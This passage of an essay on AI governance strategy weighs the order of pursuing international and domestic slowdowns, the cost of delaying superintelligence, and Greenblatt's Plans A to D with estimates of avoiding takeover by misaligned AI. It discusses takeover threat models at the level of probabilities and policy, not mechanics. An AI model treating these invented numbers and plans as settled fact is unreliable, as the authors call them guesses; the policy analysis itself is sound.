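Starting from a 15% risk, the developer should try the international slowdown first. It will probably fail, but the developer can still try the domestic limits afterward. If the slowdown succeeds, the search is over. Otherwise, the developer should try the domestic limits and then stop, whether or not they succeed, because the third project isn't worth trying at either 10% or 15%. The expected risk is 12.6%, compared with 12.9% if the domestic limits come first.

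The rule can require the developer to stop searching at 10%, still twice its limit, because searching further would add more risk than it removed. So exceeding the limit is a reason to start searching, but the limit isn't always a good guide to when to stop.

Weitzman assumed that opening one box neither reveals anything about the others nor changes what is inside them, which is doubtful for AI. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said he may regret that *AI 2040* has almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks China is more likely to agree if the United States has already adopted a good version of the rules at home. In the invented example, if domestic limits raised the chance of an international slowdown from 20% to 40%, starting at home would lower the expected risk to 12.2%, and the best order would be reversed.

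Weitzman's searcher can also go back to an earlier prize at any time, whereas a developer's fallback gets worse as rivals catch up. The path with a 15% risk depends on having a lead to use for safety. Once the lead is gone, the developer is on the 20% path with everyone else. It should therefore set a date when it will stop holding its lead in reserve for a deal and use it for safety, and it should choose that date before negotiations give it a reason to wait longer.

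### What a year of delay costs

Looking for a way to slow AI down need not delay it, but an actual slowdown would delay its benefits, and people who would have lived to enjoy them will die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom made this central to a 2026 argument, which Carlsmith summarises. The argument counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would make their lives much longer and better. Bostrom concludes that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, even a perfectly run slowdown should generally be short, perhaps a few years at most, because a decade or more would usually do these people more harm than good.

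The argument depends on how fast the danger falls, more than on how great it is at the start. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence built now would kill everyone, *m* the yearly chance of dying from something else, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would lower *r*. For someone who cares only about living to see safe superintelligence, waiting another year is worthwhile if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *r* + *d*) > 1 − *r*,

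which is roughly when *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *r*).

If *m* is the average death rate of 0.75% a year and *r* is 15%, the delay has to remove at least 0.64 percentage points of risk a year. For a very ill person with a 10% chance of dying within the year, it would have to remove about nine percentage points.

Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument but thinks leaving out future people is a glaring moral omission. He also questions whether Bostrom has correctly described what people alive today value. Carlsmith's own break-even range is 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The upper end suits someone who counts only people alive now, and the lower end suits someone who cares mainly about whether civilisation survives, for whom *m* is the 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe.

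The formula can also show when to stop waiting. The table uses invented rates of safety progress and assumes that people build superintelligence as soon as another year's delay would no longer be worthwhile.

| Risk at the start | How fast the risk falls | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | By half each year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 99% | By half each year | 7 years | 9 years |
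| 15% | By 3% of its current level each year | None | 51 years |
| 99% | By 3% of its current level each year | 53 years | 113 years |

When safety research goes well, everyone wants a fairly short delay, and even if doom is nearly certain at the start, the best delay is only two or three years longer. When research goes slowly, the best delay depends heavily on whose interests count. With a 15% risk that barely falls, people alive now would do best to build superintelligence immediately, while someone concerned with civilisation would wait half a century. Bostrom's preference for short delays is weakest in the last row, where the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

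The sums assume that a slowdown works perfectly, that safe superintelligence removes every other danger, and that the background danger stays the same. Carlsmith points out that weaker AI tools might make the world safer during a delay, which would strengthen the case for waiting. But AI might also make it easier to start a pandemic, which would weaken it. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the danger from AI would fall during a delay while other dangers rose, until waiting longer did more harm than good. Its guess is that this would take decades, though not centuries.

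Carlsmith favours a delay of at least a few years, but he criticises some of his allies. They sometimes write as if a slowdown would be worth it even if the risk from AI were 1% or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before ending one, without asking how much each further year achieves.

That challenges any fixed limit. In the top row of the table, the risk falls below 5% after two years, but people alive now should keep waiting until it is just under 1%. In the third row they shouldn't wait at all, although the risk is 15%, three times the limit. A developer that holds to 5% has to explain why it would restart in the top-row case while safety was still improving quickly, or wait in the third-row case while safety was hardly improving. It could answer that it has no right to expose other people to a 15% risk for benefits they never asked for, but the calculation doesn't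 include rights.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

A developer also needs to know what it will do if the attempt fails. In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out Plans A to D, each for a different level of political will. Plan A needs enough will for a strong international agreement, and Plan D needs very little. A government or company can use these plans to prepare for several levels without knowing which one it will face.

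Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and it uses similar labels. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures from a supplement that compares the plans. Eli Lifland, one of the six, alone estimated how each plan would turn out, assuming it begins in early 2029. The final column gives the range of odds that five of the six put on each plan happening.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
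|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown, with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | A race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

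Plan S, an indefinite halt, is missing from the table because Lifland gave no such estimates for it. The authors still take it seriously, and the reply to one critic below the AI Futures Project's announcement said that it might even be better than Plan A. Hamamoto explains that they recommend Plan A because they expect a halt to break down eventually, and by then researchers would have learned less about alignment because they had been unable to study stronger systems.

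All the estimates put the risk of a takeover far above 5%. Even for Plan A, the estimate is 28%, nearly twice the 15% chance of catastrophe that Kokotajlo cites for it. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

All five authors thought Plan D was the most likely. Larsen gave it 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. It is somewhat unclear how likely they thought Plan A was, because 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it".

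Kokotajlo revised his own odds within weeks, after *Pacing the Frontier* came out in late July 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo became substantially more hopeful that people would choose a better plan. Kokotajlo stressed that the numbers were guesses and that the revision also reflected other evidence from the previous two months. On Lawfare's podcast a few days later, he said that until recently the companies had basically been promising Plan D. His revision doesn't account for the setback in September, when President Trump rejected a slowdown.

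### Improving the fallback or pursuing the deal

Lifland's estimates are useful for deciding how to divide effort between creating the best option and improving the fallback. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points, compared with 0.15 points for a shift from Plan D to Plan C. So a campaign that made Plan C ten percentage points more likely would do about as much good as one that made Plan A three points more likely. If companies are much easier to persuade than governments, working on the fallback could do more good, even in the view of someone who thinks Plan A is far better.

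The other authors' estimates imply different ways of dividing the effort. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D and 30% under Plan C, while no author gives less than 70% under Plan A. On his numbers, most of the gain comes from the international deal. Greenblatt gives 55% under Plan D and about 80% under Plan C, and the highest figure any author gives for Plan A is 81%. On Greenblatt's numbers, persuading one company to use its lead well would achieve nearly everything a treaty could, at least against this danger. The estimates may not all be for the same versions of the plans, but they show that people who believe alignment is fairly easy have much less reason to risk a lead on negotiations.

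### What each fallback asks of a careful developer

Plan D involves very little safety work. The supplement defines it as companies devoting at least 1% of their resources to safety, and Lifland expects safety researchers to do about 200 years of work in total, compared with a million years under Plan A. A careful developer in this position has to choose the few safety measures that barely slow it down, and decide in advance what evidence would make it stop anyway.

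Under Plan C, the developer must have a lead and be willing to use it to slow down for at least a month. In the scenario, the leading company pauses reluctantly, competitors catch up, and the pause soon ends. A company can avoid wasting such a short pause by deciding beforehand which research it will do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company in this situation, with notes on what to change if events don't go as expected.

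Plan C+ requires a government to act, so the developer's task is to support rules that will also bind its rivals, and then follow them. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that to about 10%. A developer could offer to accept such a cap before Congress passed one, if its competitors had to accept it too.

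Plan B may be the hardest for a careful developer to accept. The American companies would merge their staff, computing power and algorithms into one project under the president's ultimate control. A government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with a higher risk of war and more concentrated power. The developer would have the most influence before the merger, when it could still ask for a binding promise that the project would use its lead to work on safety.

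The attempt is meant to create two options, Plan S and Plan A. Under Plan S, the developer would stop training new models but could keep selling access to existing ones. Under Plan A, it would also have to publish its research methods and let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

That last demand matters even to a developer that expects the attempt to fail. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plans B, C and D can each serve as a backup if negotiations break down. In the project's short scenarios, negotiations break down because the United States won't let China check whether American companies are complying. A developer could remove one reason for that refusal years before any talks by making its data centres easy to inspect without exposing its secrets.

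Much of this preparation is useful under several plans. Better security protects a lead under Plans B and C and makes cheating harder under Plan A, and alignment research helps under all of them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends combining measures that depend on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. If three measures each had an independent 50% chance of working, a plan that needed only one of them would have an 87.5% chance of success, while a plan that needed all three would have a 12.5% chance. Real measures often fail together, for instance when a government loses interest in safety, so a developer should include some that don't depend on governments.

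### If the new option later collapses

An agreement can also fail after it has begun, and the world may then be more dangerous than if nobody had signed, because countries will have built many more chips in the meantime. In the running example, if a slowdown had a 30% chance of collapsing after it started, leaving a 20% risk, arranging one would be worth much less. The average risk afterwards would be 8.8% instead of 4%, and an attempt that used up part of the lead would need a 24% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 15%.

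The AI Futures Project tries to deal with this by making progress reversible. Under Plan A, countries would fit new data centres with switches that let a rival disable them, or build them where a rival could easily destroy them. For example, China might put its data centres in Canada, and the United States its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new computing power, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped. In the invented example, a collapse would then leave a 15% risk instead of 20%, and the attempt would need a 21% chance of success.

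Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat probably wouldn't hold a deal together. Destroying the data centres would immediately harm a country's own citizens and companies. It wouldn't help China win the race either, because the United States is already ahead and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the machines. So the threat is believable only while both governments remain convinced that a fast race would be intolerably dangerous, and a new president might not share that view. A developer that joins a slowdown should therefore keep its fallback plan up to date throughout.
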